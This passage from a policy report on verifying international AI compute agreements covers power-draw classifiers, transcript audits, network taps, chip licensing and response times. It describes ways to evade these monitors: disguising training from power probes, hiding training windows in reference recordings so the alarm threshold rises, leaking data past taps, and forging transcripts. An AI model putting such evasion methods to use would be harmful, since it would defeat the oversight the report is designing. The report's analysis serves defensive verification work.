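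Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at ten million readings a second. The traces covered 17 openly released language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. On models that weren't used to train it, their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, whereas always guessing the most common answer would have scored 55%. A slower probe may be enough, since accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second.

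The clearest sign of training was the weight update, which never happens during inference. The chip's memory speed limits this step, so the processor has less to do and the power draw dips briefly.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises. For each one, they trained the classifier on the other three and tested it on the one left out. It detected at least 99% of the jobs under three of the disguises and 48–88% under the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a test that checks only for the weight update raised the last figure to at least 98% but caused some additional false alarms.

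The disguises slowed training by 28–69%, so a 90-day run would take between about 125 and 290 days, which gives the defender more time.

### Finding the rhythm in a site's power

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask how much a verifier could learn from one power meter for a whole site. They had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated one. In the simulation, either a training run or inference takes 90% of the site's AI power, and eight smaller training jobs share the rest. The detector has to classify the main workload as training or inference using five minutes of readings.

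The rhythm of a real run drifts, because one overheating chip or congested cable can slow down all the chips. A simple test for a steady rhythm detected 98% of the simulated runs when the rhythm didn't drift, but only 59% when it drifted slightly. The researchers therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave detection. It cuts the recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece, and looks for a frequency that stays strong from piece to piece while changing only slowly.

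With a false-alarm rate of 1%, this method detected at least 96% of the training runs, even with the largest drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Most had almost no effect on the detector, but the best one hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. That method didn't slow the chips down, but the model learned less from the same amount of computing, so the operator needed 93% more compute to get an equally good model.

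For the forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP, a 93% overhead would mean using about 62,000 H100s instead of 32,000, or training for 174 days instead of 90. At Spheron's price, the run would cost about $171 million more. The 93% comes from training a very small model (30 million weights), and careful tuning reduced it to 81%. Nobody knows what the figure would be for a leading model.

### Checking against recorded permitted work

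A classifier is weakest against disguises it hasn't seen. The verifier can avoid this problem by recording what the permitted work looks like and flagging anything that differs from it. A disguised job then has to look like the specific work the operator declared, which is harder than not looking like training.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this with a probe on one H200. The permitted work was reading users' prompts, writing answers and idling. A program learned from recordings of that work and scored each new five-second window by how unusual it was. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 95% of windows in separate recordings of permitted work stayed below. An alarm started when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

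Kimpson hid short episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among periods of permitted inference. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. An alarm was already active at the start of 47 episodes, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds.

A classifier trained on labelled examples from the same chip also detected all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms in about half an hour of inference, while the check against recorded work raised none. Kimpson also tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, and they did much worse. One flagged every window of prompt reading as training, and the other completely missed the best-hidden training job. All of these recordings came from the same model of chip, so a classifier that works in one laboratory may not work in another even when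 the chip model is the same.

This check has a different weakness because it flags any undeclared work. When the chip ran non-AI jobs that weren't on the list, the monitor's alarm was on 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which warrants investigation but may have an innocent explanation.

The check therefore suits a site covered by an agreement, where the operator can list everything the chips are allowed to do. A cloud provider with thousands of customers can't record every permitted job in advance, so it would have to rely on a classifier and accept that it might miss a job disguised in a new way.

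### How a bad recording blinds the monitor

The verifier has to record the permitted work on the operator's chips, and mistakes in these reference recordings can ruin the check. If inspectors record the chip generating answers but not idling, the monitor will treat idling as suspicious. When Kimpson tried this, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, which made it useless but also made the fault obvious.

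The problem is much worse if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is making the recordings that set the threshold. The threshold is set so that 95% of the recorded windows score below it. Training windows get high scores, so once they make up 5% of the recordings, the threshold rises to the level of those scores. Hidden training can then stay below it.

Kimpson added 18 windows of training to 340 windows of permitted work, or 90 seconds of training in about half an hour of recording. Detection of the best-hidden job fell to zero. The higher threshold also reduced false alarms, so the verifier would have thought the monitor was working better.

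An honest mistake can have the same effect. In another test, the recordings used to set the threshold included idling, but the recordings the program learned from didn't. The program therefore gave idling high scores, which pushed the threshold up. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

Inspectors can guard against this by supervising the recordings and by regularly running a known training job to see whether the monitor flags it. After the mistake with idling, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so a single test would have exposed the problem. But after the 18 windows of secret training, it still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training while missing the best-hidden job. The test job therefore has to resemble permitted work as closely as a real disguised job would. This makes the method somewhat less appealing, because the verifier again has to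 guess what disguises an operator might use.

The recordings should also cover several days. Kimpson found that a reference recorded in a few minutes on one day flagged 29% of the permitted inference on other days.

### False alarms on 100,000 chips

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip. If 100,000 chips each had the same rate, the verifier would receive

100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,400 false alarms an hour

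If each took ten minutes to check, about 1,900 people would have to be working on them at all times.

The true number could be lower or far higher, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no false alarms during the 0.475 hours of inference, but such a short test can't rule out a rate of 6.3 an hour, which would be 630,000 an hour across 100,000 busy chips. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would have a similar problem, because its false-alarm rate of 3.1% means it would be flagging about 3,100 of every 100,000 chips that aren't being misused at any moment.

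For the whole site to have only one false alarm a day, each chip could raise only one every 274 years. Recording one chip for a day can't show that a monitor's false alarm rate is that low, so the verifier has to pool evidence from many chips, or over time, before deciding to investigate.

Pooling alarms across chips works because a large training run affects thousands of them at once. Suppose a verifier monitors 100,000 chips, and each chip doing permitted work has a 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged at any given moment. On average, 100 chips will be falsely flagged, and if the false alarms are independent, the number will almost never exceed 150, so the verifier can ignore anything below that. A hidden job on 1,000 chips would raise the number to about 1,100 if the monitor flagged all of them, but a job on 20 chips would go unnoticed.

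But false alarms aren't always independent. A software update could change how permitted work looks on every chip, triggering thousands of false alarms at once. The verifier would then have to make new reference recordings and be sure that the operator wasn't using the update to hide prohibited work.

Kimpson and colleagues pool evidence over time instead. They compare each five-minute recording of the site's power with 5,000 simulated recordings in which the main job is inference. Let p be the share of those that look at least as much like training. The verifier keeps a running total that starts at 1, and multiplies it after each recording by

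1 / (2√p)

A recording that looks more like training than 99% of the innocent ones has a p of 0.01 and multiplies the total by 5. A typical innocent recording has a p of 0.5 and multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds 1,000, which takes five recordings in a row with a p of 0.01. At an innocent site the multiplier averages 1, so the chance of the total ever exceeding 1,000 is at most 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. This guarantee assumes that the recordings are independent.

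If a verifier watched 1,000 innocent sites and reacted to single recordings with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would get about 2,900 false alarms a day. With the pooled test, it should expect only about one of the 1,000 sites ever to raise a false alarm.

Even against the best concealment, the pooled test caught 44% of the simulated runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Detection within a day leaves plenty of time to stop the 90-day run in the earlier example. An 87% chance of detection is also well above the 32% that was enough to deter a violation in Gan's example.

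For nearly all of the other 13% of runs, the total didn't tend to grow, so this test would probably never catch them, however long they lasted. A verifier who can't tolerate even one missed run needs another method as well.

### What the readings leave open

All of this evidence comes from small tests or simulations. The two probe studies each used a single H200, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights. Nobody has published a test of the site-meter method on a real datacentre. A single chip is a poor substitute for a datacentre because it has no other chips to exchange results with. One A100, an older Nvidia chip, drew about 370 watts, and the rhythm changed that by only a few watts.

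The simulated detector also searches only for steps that last between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. Some measured swings repeat much more slowly. A verifier could search for slower rhythms too, but it would have to analyse longer pieces of the recording.

Many operators already smooth out the rhythm in their power draw for reasons unrelated to hiding. At its 150-megawatt site, Meta used software that removed the visible training pulses from the power draw and reduced performance by less than 3%. Nvidia has built power smoothing into its GB200 generation, and Jensen and colleagues have built a prototype battery system that does the same for a rack of chips. In the site simulation, detection barely declined when the power equipment removed half of the swing, but could fall to about half when it removed 90% or more.

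If batteries do the smoothing, the verifier can put the meter between the batteries and the chips, where the swings in power draw are still visible. Moving the meter doesn't help if the smoothing happens on the chips themselves. Grid operators have good reasons to want the swings gone, so a government that needs to see them may have to choose between the two aims or require a different kind of monitoring.

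Some harmless jobs, such as processing a large batch of questions together or sending requests to a model at regular intervals, have a rhythm like that of training. A chip's power controls can also produce a slow rhythm. The verifier could keep a list of known harmless rhythms at each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, but an operator who knew the list could exploit it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that training and inference may come to look more alike as the technology changes, which would weaken every classifier described here.

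Recognising training also doesn't establish how much of it there was. This matters if an agreement allows small runs and forbids large ones. The obvious approach is to work backwards from the total energy, but the energy needed for one operation varies with the type of number, the data and the chip's settings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these differences on A100s. In the worst case, the power readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do at full speed in its declared number format. (The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a faster format.)

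With the strictest additional checks, including rerunning the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%. If that also held for 32,000 H100s over 90 days, an operator could still hide about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for the largest models.

Finally, none of these readings shows what a job is for. A model that helps design medicines and one that helps design weapons can produce the same rhythm. Kimpson's monitor flagged a job that went through all the steps of training but discarded every change to the weights, so an alarm doesn't prove that anyone has trained a model. The methods also do little to catch someone running a stolen model on rented chips, because that is inference, and a classifier that looks for training isn't designed to flag it.

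## Checking an operator's account of its work

A verifier can learn more by making the operator declare every large job and then checking the declarations. Each declaration is a specific claim, for example that 2,000 chips trained a certain model on certain data in March, so the verifier can test it instead of searching through everything the chips might have done. This also shifts the burden of proof to the operator, because an operator who can't back up a declaration has broken the agreement even if nobody finds a forbidden model.

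In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues list what the verifier then has to establish:

- The operator really did the jobs it declared, in the way it declared.
- Those jobs follow the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large job.
- The operator has no undeclared clusters.

Searches for hidden sites and checks on chips' locations are meant to find undeclared clusters. Comparing power readings with recordings of permitted work, as Kimpson does, can help show that the declared chips did only that work. To check the operator's declarations, the verifier needs records that the operator can't rewrite afterwards.

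### Shavit's design

Shavit proposed a way to get such records in 2023. The design relies on hashes. A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file, like a fingerprint. Anyone who has the file can recalculate the hash, but nobody can work out the file from the hash, or in practice find a different file that gives the same one. The scheme has seven steps:

1. Governments keep a chip registry, starting at the factories, so that nobody can build up a large unlisted stock.
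2. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days, each chip's built-in software pauses the job and copies the model weights in the chip's memory to the operator's storage. It keeps a hash of this snapshot where the operator can't change it.
3. During training, the operator saves a transcript, which consists of the code and settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and regular copies of all the weights, called checkpoints. The verifier gets only hashes of these.
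4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the registry. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
5. For each hash, the operator must produce the transcript of the run that led to those weights.
6. The verifier reruns a few stretches of the transcript. It starts from one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data, and checks that the result is close to the next checkpoint.
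7. If the transcript holds up, the verifier can add up the compute, examine the data and test the finished model against the rules.

A snapshot covers only the part of the model that was on one chip, but that part contains millions of numbers or more, and they are the almost unique result of one particular training run. An invented transcript therefore shouldn't reproduce them as the true one does. Checking only a few stretches of the training also saves compute, since rerunning all of it would take as much as the original run.

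The main weakness is that an invented transcript might pass. Other researchers have produced false transcripts that passed an earlier version of the rerunning test, and Shavit leaves the search for a provably secure version to future work. A state might spend more on a forgery than it spent on the training. Shavit suggests that operators log a hash of their data and settings before training begins, when they can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. This is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during training. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does.

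The scheme also does not cover every chip. AI chips are also used for work such as climate modelling, which has no model weights to record. Shavit would exempt some chips until there is a reliable way to recognise training, so the guarantee covers only the chips that the operator lets the verifier monitor.

### How many chips to inspect

The earlier formula for finding missing chips works here too. If a share f of an operator's chips does forbidden work and inspectors check s chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one guilty chip is

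1 − (1 − f)^s

For a 95% chance, s has to be about 3 divided by f.

| Share of chips doing forbidden work | Inspections for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |

Finding large misuse this way therefore takes far fewer inspections than finding small misuse. If a country has a million AI chips and uses 32,000 of them for a forbidden training run, 93 inspections are enough. If it uses 16 of them to run a stolen model, inspectors would have to check about 170,000 chips, or 17% of the total.

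The formula assumes that an inspection always exposes a misused chip. If it does so with probability d, then f × d replaces f. With one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip used on a run for 30 days has a 95% chance of holding a snapshot of it, so missing snapshots reduce detection only slightly. If forged transcripts passed half the time, the verifier would need twice as many inspections, and if they always passed, no number of inspections would be enough.

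Shavit estimates how many inspectors the world would need to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. If the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, this would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. At 1,000 inspections per inspector per year, that is 232 inspectors, compared with about 280 at the IAEA in 2021. The number of inspections grows in proportion to the world's total computing power. The example assumes the equivalent of 30 million H100s, and about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025, so a real inspectorate would soon have to be larger than this.

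These figures apply only to catching runs of at least twice the legal limit. A snapshot from before a run reached the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped there. The verifier can set its own target at half the legal limit, which doubles the number of inspections.

Sampling can also detect a run early enough to stop it. If inspectors check ten chips a day in the country with a million chips, they have a 97% chance of finding a snapshot of the 32,000-chip run within its first 20 days, before it has done a quarter of its work. The snapshot shows only that a run is under way, but an undeclared run is already a violation if the agreement requires operators to declare large runs before they start.

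### What researchers have built since

Researchers have mostly worked on the reruns. Chips round off numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them, so two runs of the same training can give different results even if the operator is honest. *OVIG* (2026) presents an audit that accepts differences up to a limit set by experiment, because exact reruns are hard to combine with the shortcuts that make training fast. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that lets a customer pick a small part of a fine-tuning job after the job has finished. The system reruns that part inside a protected area of a processor and compares the result with the stored record.

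Exact reruns are becoming practical for inference. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a complete design, argues that a verifier can reproduce the original arithmetic exactly, even on different hardware, if the operator records only a few facts, such as the software version, how it split the model between chips, and how many requests the chips handled at once. The draft's author has done this for a model with four billion weights.

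With a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, an operator could prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the model or the data, and nobody would have to rerun the calculation. But these proofs are still slow. The draft cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) correctly. Without the proof, the calculation takes less than a second. Proofs this slow may be acceptable for a few thousand random checks, but not for a whole training run.

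Signed training records exist on a small scale. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working platform that runs training jobs and signs a record of the data, settings and results, so that others can later detect changes. So far it handles only fairly simple models for tables and images.

Nobody has combined these parts into a system that could audit a leading training run. False mismatches would also have to be very rare. If one honest rerun in 1,000 failed to match, a verifier who made 30,000 checks would have about 30 failures to explain.

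### Accounting for chip-hours

A transcript can show that a declared job was real, but not that the chips did nothing else. To check for other work, the verifier uses compute accounting. It works out how much computing the operator's chips could have done, subtracts the jobs it has checked, and sees whether the remaining capacity is enough for a violation.

100,000 H100s can perform at most about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A verifier who wants to rule out smaller runs needs more exact accounts.

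| Forbidden run | Share of the site's capacity | Share the operator must account for |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 13% | 87% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.13% | 99.87% |

The strictest power-based checks left up to 5.9% of capacity unexplained. If that held for a whole site, the accounts could rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP but not one of 10^25 FLOP.

Real jobs make the accounting harder because they rarely use more than about 40% of a chip's peak speed. As well as comparing operations, the verifier has to know how long each declared job should have taken on those chips and how much power it should have drawn. If a rerun suggests that a job needed 700 chip-days and the operator declared 1,000, the operator has to explain the other 300. Baker and colleagues list this kind of modelling among the unsolved research problems.

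An operator's account also has to cover idle chips. A verifier could fill a chip's memory with random data, leaving no room for a model, and ask for pieces of the data at unpredictable moments. The *system overview* estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, and filling their storage drives hours. Nobody has yet shown that the timing of the replies can reveal which server holds the data.

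Scher and Thiergart think that checking only the largest jobs, though it would save effort, is unlikely to work between states, because a state is in effect the only customer for its own chips and can divide a large job into small ones that look harmless. An operator's account therefore has to cover the whole site.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges and security teams already use taps to monitor traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every connection between an AI datacentre and the outside world.

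The tap calculates hashes of everything that goes in or out and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A glass splitter divides the light in the outgoing fibre, so the operator gets an identical copy of what the verifier receives and can confirm that it contains only hashes. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator must bring the matching data to a sealed facility, where computers check it against the hashes and rerun the work that supposedly produced it. Neither party has to trust the other's chips.

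Software can check these records, so samples can be much larger than when inspectors check chips by hand. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks will find at least one false record 96% of the time. At Shavit's rate, checking 3,200 chips by hand would take three inspectors a year. But even automatic sampling would almost certainly miss a single harmful answer among a billion harmless ones.

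A tap at the edge of the site is meant to stop the results of hidden work from getting out. It doesn't detect the work itself, and some results could still slip through. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator with full control of a 200,000-chip cluster's answers could get about 40 megabits a second past the checks in the worst case. At that rate, the operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The leak would shrink towards zero if the verifier could reproduce every answer exactly. They cite software released by the Chinese company DeepSeek that makes a leading model's outputs repeatable with supposedly little loss of speed.

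The device doesn't exist yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which is very little for something an arms-control agreement could depend on. The design assumes that guards can keep every other channel closed, including radio signals and power lines.

Tapping the traffic between chips inside a cluster would show much more, because training can't proceed without it. But Baker and colleagues point out that manufacturers often package the connections with the chips, so tapping every connection would require redesigned hardware.

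### Attestation by the chips themselves

A chip that starts only with approved software could also sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. This is the most direct evidence available. Chipmakers can build in this capability, and several already sell chips with some of the necessary features.

The operator has physical possession of the chip, and a rival state may not trust the company that made it. Security features have a poor record even against weaker opponents. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module, and 55 flaws revealed in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's protected-computing features. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

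Samar Ansari argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that tampering with chips doesn't have to be impossible, as long as it leaves marks that an inspector can find. A state laboratory might be able to open and alter one chip, but altering thousands would be implausibly expensive. Combined with random inspections, that is a convincing answer to attacks on individual chips. It doesn't work against a flaw that someone adds to the design or at the factory, because every chip has the flaw and none looks unusual.

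### Employees, inspectors and intelligence agencies

People who take part in a violation can reveal it. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94%. But a state would choose a small group and vet it carefully. With 20 people and a 0.1% chance each, the chance of at least one report would fall to 2%.

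Baker and colleagues suggest ways to raise these odds. An agreement could let employees see some of what their employer has declared, since they can't report a false statement they have never read. Regular in-person meetings with the verifier would make employees harder to silence. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and compare their answers. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, but they may be unable to show it to anyone else.

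Governments could set all this up quickly because it needs no new technology. It may become less effective as AI systems take over more of the engineering, since a secret project will then need few people beyond those who build and maintain the datacentre.

### Six approaches and the weakest point

Baker and colleagues group these tools into six approaches, or layers, and argue that each could in principle check everything on their list. They relied on published work and 18 expert interviews. The table gives the main assumption behind each approach.

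| Approach | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Nobody has corrupted the design or altered the chips unnoticed |
| Network taps | No unmonitored connection leaves the site |
| Power meters and other sensors, with reruns | Forged records fail the reruns, and small gaps in the accounts are tolerable |
| Whistleblowers | At least one participant is willing to report |
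| Interviews | Participants can't all lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | The agency has access, and other governments believe it |

As in the search for hidden sites, combining approaches helps most when they fail for different reasons. A flaw in a chip, for example, doesn't make employees less willing to report a violation. The approaches can also strengthen one another, because corrupting a chip design or bypassing a tap requires engineers, and any of them might reveal it.

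However, some of the six methods could fail together. A small, loyal team would defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and might escape intelligence agencies too. Taps and sensors both depend on guards at the site and a trusted place to analyse the data. In the worst case, a verifier using all six methods may have only about three independent chances to detect misuse.

The layers also have to cover every way of cheating. Suppose a verifier has a 99% chance of catching a false declaration, a 95% chance of catching a hidden job on declared chips, and a 30% chance of finding an undeclared cluster. An operator who knows this will build an undeclared cluster, so the chance of catching that operator is about 30%. Spending more money on better reruns would not raise that chance until the search for hidden clusters improves.

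### Which tools are ready

Ansari surveyed 20 hardware-level mechanisms in April 2026 and rated how close each is to use. On-site inspections, cloud providers' records and export controls work today. Chip registries and software-based location checks need engineering but no fundamental research. Chips that count their own operations and transcripts like Shavit's still need research and development, and a system in which several governments must jointly approve a training run is only a concept.

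Ansari then compared the mechanisms with what different kinds of agreement require. Domestic regulation can rely mostly on tools that are available now or will be soon. A treaty between many states requires six core mechanisms, of which only inspections and supply-chain controls are ready or nearly ready. The other four, including one that would let chips enforce limits themselves, need research.

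Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If work started now, enough chips would have them between 2032 and 2034. Governments have the power to demand new features because chipmaking is concentrated, and Ansari expects that concentration to last until sometime between 2032 and 2036.

The ratings are one researcher's reading of public literature, and secret work may be further along. The survey covers only hardware, so it leaves out whistleblowers, and it doesn't assess taps of the kind that Cankaya and colleagues propose. These omissions matter because whistleblowers and taps could both be used with chips that are already installed. The target in the *system overview* is equipment that a verifier could add within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally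 less than 1%. For 32,000 H100s at $30,000 each, 1% would be about $10 million. If the taps pass their first real tests, a treaty might not have to wait for new chips.

### Protecting trade and military secrets

No company will hand its model to a rival's inspectors, and a declaration contains information a spy would want, so Shavit and later designers keep the data on the operator's side and give the verifier only hashes. The reruns happen in a trusted cluster, a small set of computers with no outside connection. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply and secure the computers, while the operator controls the room around them and everything that leaves it. An operator who doesn't want inspectors in its datacentre could remove the storage drives from the selected servers and send the servers to a neutral site.

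Nuclear inspectors have used the same idea. A system called CIVET analyses the radiation from a warhead, which could reveal the warhead's design, but shows the inspectors only a pass or a fail. For AI, the *system overview* proposes at least three separate computers, including one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. A result leaves the room only if all the computers agree on it.

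A pass or fail result reveals very little about a model. Even 30,000 such results amount to less than four kilobytes, whereas the weights may fill a terabyte. Releasing only these results should therefore protect trade secrets well enough, provided the room really is sealed.

Military secrets are harder to protect because a single answer to the verifier can reveal one. For example, a government may not want to confirm that it has trained a model on sonar recordings, but the verifier can't check a rule about training data without asking about the data. Disclosing datacentre locations may be less of an obstacle, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Exempting military datacentres would be the simplest solution, but an exemption that covered 32,000 H100s would allow a training run of 10^26 FLOP every 90 days.

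## Acting on a detection, and limits that need none

Someone has to act on an alarm before any chips stop, and the response time R depends on who that is. If the misuse would be over before anyone could act, the defender needs hardware that limits what the chips can do even when no alarm has been raised.

### From the alarm to the penalty

The defender checks an alarm by looking for an innocent explanation. A cloud provider can phone the customer and ask whether the job is theirs. A treaty verifier can ask the operator which declared job the chips were running, and rerun part of it.

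Who may act depends on who holds the chips. A provider's contract normally allows it to suspend a customer, but a provider can't suspend an operator that owns its chips, and a suspended customer can go to a provider in another country. A regulator has to order the operator to stop, usually under a specific law or with a court's approval. Treaty parties have to persuade the government of the country where the chips are.

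If the alarm concerns a stolen credential, the provider has to cancel the credential and every token issued with it. Closing one account may warn an intruder who has others, so investigators sometimes prefer to watch for a while. Watching is reasonable when someone is stealing computing power, but not when the account can read model weights, because copying them may take only 13 minutes.

Cutting a large cluster's outside connections keeps anyone from removing the model, but a training run at a single site can continue without them. To stop the run, the operator also has to pause the job or cut the power. Pausing first is better because a chip loses its working memory when the power goes off, and the weights in that memory may be the best evidence of what the job was.

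Penalties come much later. Since 2024, the US government has been investigating whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China, and the case was still open in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. A penalty that takes years can still deter a company that plans to stay in business, but a front company may no longer exist by then.

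### How long a response takes

The table gives rough estimates for an alarm at a cluster of 32,000 H100s. They are judgements, not measurements.

| Step | Cloud provider | National regulator | Treaty parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the alarm | 10 minutes to a day | 2–5 days | 1–4 weeks |
| Decide to act | Minutes, if staff have standing authority | 1–10 days | 1–6 months |
| Stop the chips | Under an hour | About a day, through the operator | A few days if the host government agrees |
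| Total response time (R) | Under an hour to about a day | 4–16 days | 6 weeks to 7 months, or never |
| Investigate and penalise | Days to weeks | 1–3 years | Years |

A regulator can act faster if it is already investigating, as in the New Jersey smuggling case, where agents seized the equipment the next day. The treaty estimate allows time for the accused government to explain itself and for the other parties to meet.

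A provider could therefore stop a 90-day training run even if it took weeks to notice the run. A regulator would have to notice within about 74 days, and treaty parties within about 48 days at best. If a site the size of Colossus 2 finished the same run in two days, only the provider could respond in time.

### Stopping a cluster by mistake

At Spheron's price, stopping 32,000 H100s for a day wastes about $2 million of chip time, and stopping Colossus 2 for a day would waste about $95 million. A training run can restart from its last checkpoint, so if the operator saves one every hour, the run loses half an hour of work on average, worth about $42,000 on the smaller cluster. Stopping inference does more harm to other people. If the 32,000 chips were running 2,000 copies of a model and each copy was serving 1,000 users, two million people would lose the service at once.

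Let q be the chance that the alarm is genuine, B the harm that a pause would prevent, and C the cost of pausing permitted work. Pausing is worthwhile if

q × B > (1 − q) × C

If a one-day pause costs $2 million and the misuse would cause $1 billion in harm, pausing is worthwhile if even one alarm in 500 is genuine. If checking the alarm takes ten days, the cost rises to $20 million and about one alarm in 50 has to be genuine. Faster confirmation therefore makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence.

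Treaty parties could use this by agreeing on the response in advance. For example, an operator might have to pause its chips within a day of an unexplained alarm and could restart them once the verifier accepted an explanation. If the operator complied, this would cut R from months to a day. If it refused, the other parties would learn that something was probably wrong, but the chips would keep running.

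### Licences that a chip must renew

Offline licensing makes stopping the default. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes how it could work using firmware, the software built into a chip:

1. A regulator signs a licence that gives a particular chip a certain allowance of work.
2. The chip checks the signature, makes sure it hasn't used the licence before, and adds the amount to its allowance.
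3. The chip counts its own work, for instance in clock cycles (the ticks that pace its calculations).
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip looks for another licence in its memory, and halts if there is none.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out that the chip doesn't have to be online, because someone can bring the licence on a storage device. Storing several licences protects honest owners from interruptions, but it also gives a smuggler more time to use the chip.

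Licences are most useful for smuggled chips. With location verification, a missing chip only stops responding, and somebody has to find out why, whereas a licensed chip stops working once its allowance runs out unless its new owner can get a renewal. If smugglers took 32,000 H100s with 30 days of allowance left on each, the chips could do about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP of training, a third of the 10^26 FLOP run used as an example throughout this report. With seven days left, they could do about 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

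Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a chip without a licence slows to 1% of its speed instead of stopping completely. Intel already does something similar by selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock. At 1% speed, the 32,000 chips would need almost 25 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Together they would still have the computing power of 320 H100s, which is enough for 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

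A smuggler with the chips in hand will try to defeat the counter. To make this harder, James Petrie proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Nobody has built a working version, and Ansari judges that such switches still need research and development. The firmware version could be ready sooner because it needs less new hardware, but it would be easier to tamper with.

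Licences do little to stop an operator who is entitled to them from doing forbidden work. *Near-Term Enforcement* aims only to switch chips on or off, not to control what they do. The regulator could ration the allowance, but training and inference use it up in the same way, so a company that serves millions of users could ask for enough to train a large model too. A thief using a customer's credential would also be running on properly licensed chips.

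### Limits on the traffic between chips

Training a large model requires fast connections between thousands of chips, while inference requires them only within the small group of chips that runs one copy of the model. Limiting traffic between groups should therefore hinder training much more than inference.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a limit on communication between chips. In one, the manufacturer assembles a fixed group of chips, called a pod, that communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything else. In the other, each chip checks the identity of the chips it is connected to and exchanges data with no more than a set number of them. A regulator can raise that number for an operator with permission to train large models.

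Scher and Thiergart give the example of a pod of 128 chips. If the chips were H100s, the pod alone would take more than 60 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but just over seven months to reach 10^24, the size at which Scher and colleagues would ban a run.

The limit has to be much lower than the one the US government has considered. Ansari traces the idea to a BIS request for comment about a limit of one gigabyte a second outside the pod. At that speed, a full update to a model with a trillion weights would take about 17 minutes to send. That would rule out ordinary training, which exchanges updates about every second. But INTELLECT-1's developers exchanged updates only every 38 minutes, and a run like that could continue under the limit.

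Inference on text needs far less capacity. If the 128 chips run eight copies of the model, and each copy sends 1,000 users 200 bytes a second, the total is 1.6 megabytes a second. A limit of 10 megabytes a second would leave plenty of room for that, but a full update would take 28 hours, so the pods could exchange at most 77 in 90 days. Nobody has shown that a leading model could be trained that way. Images and video need more capacity, so a limit that allowed them would also allow more training. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would stop leading training runs without also stopping legitimate scientific computing.

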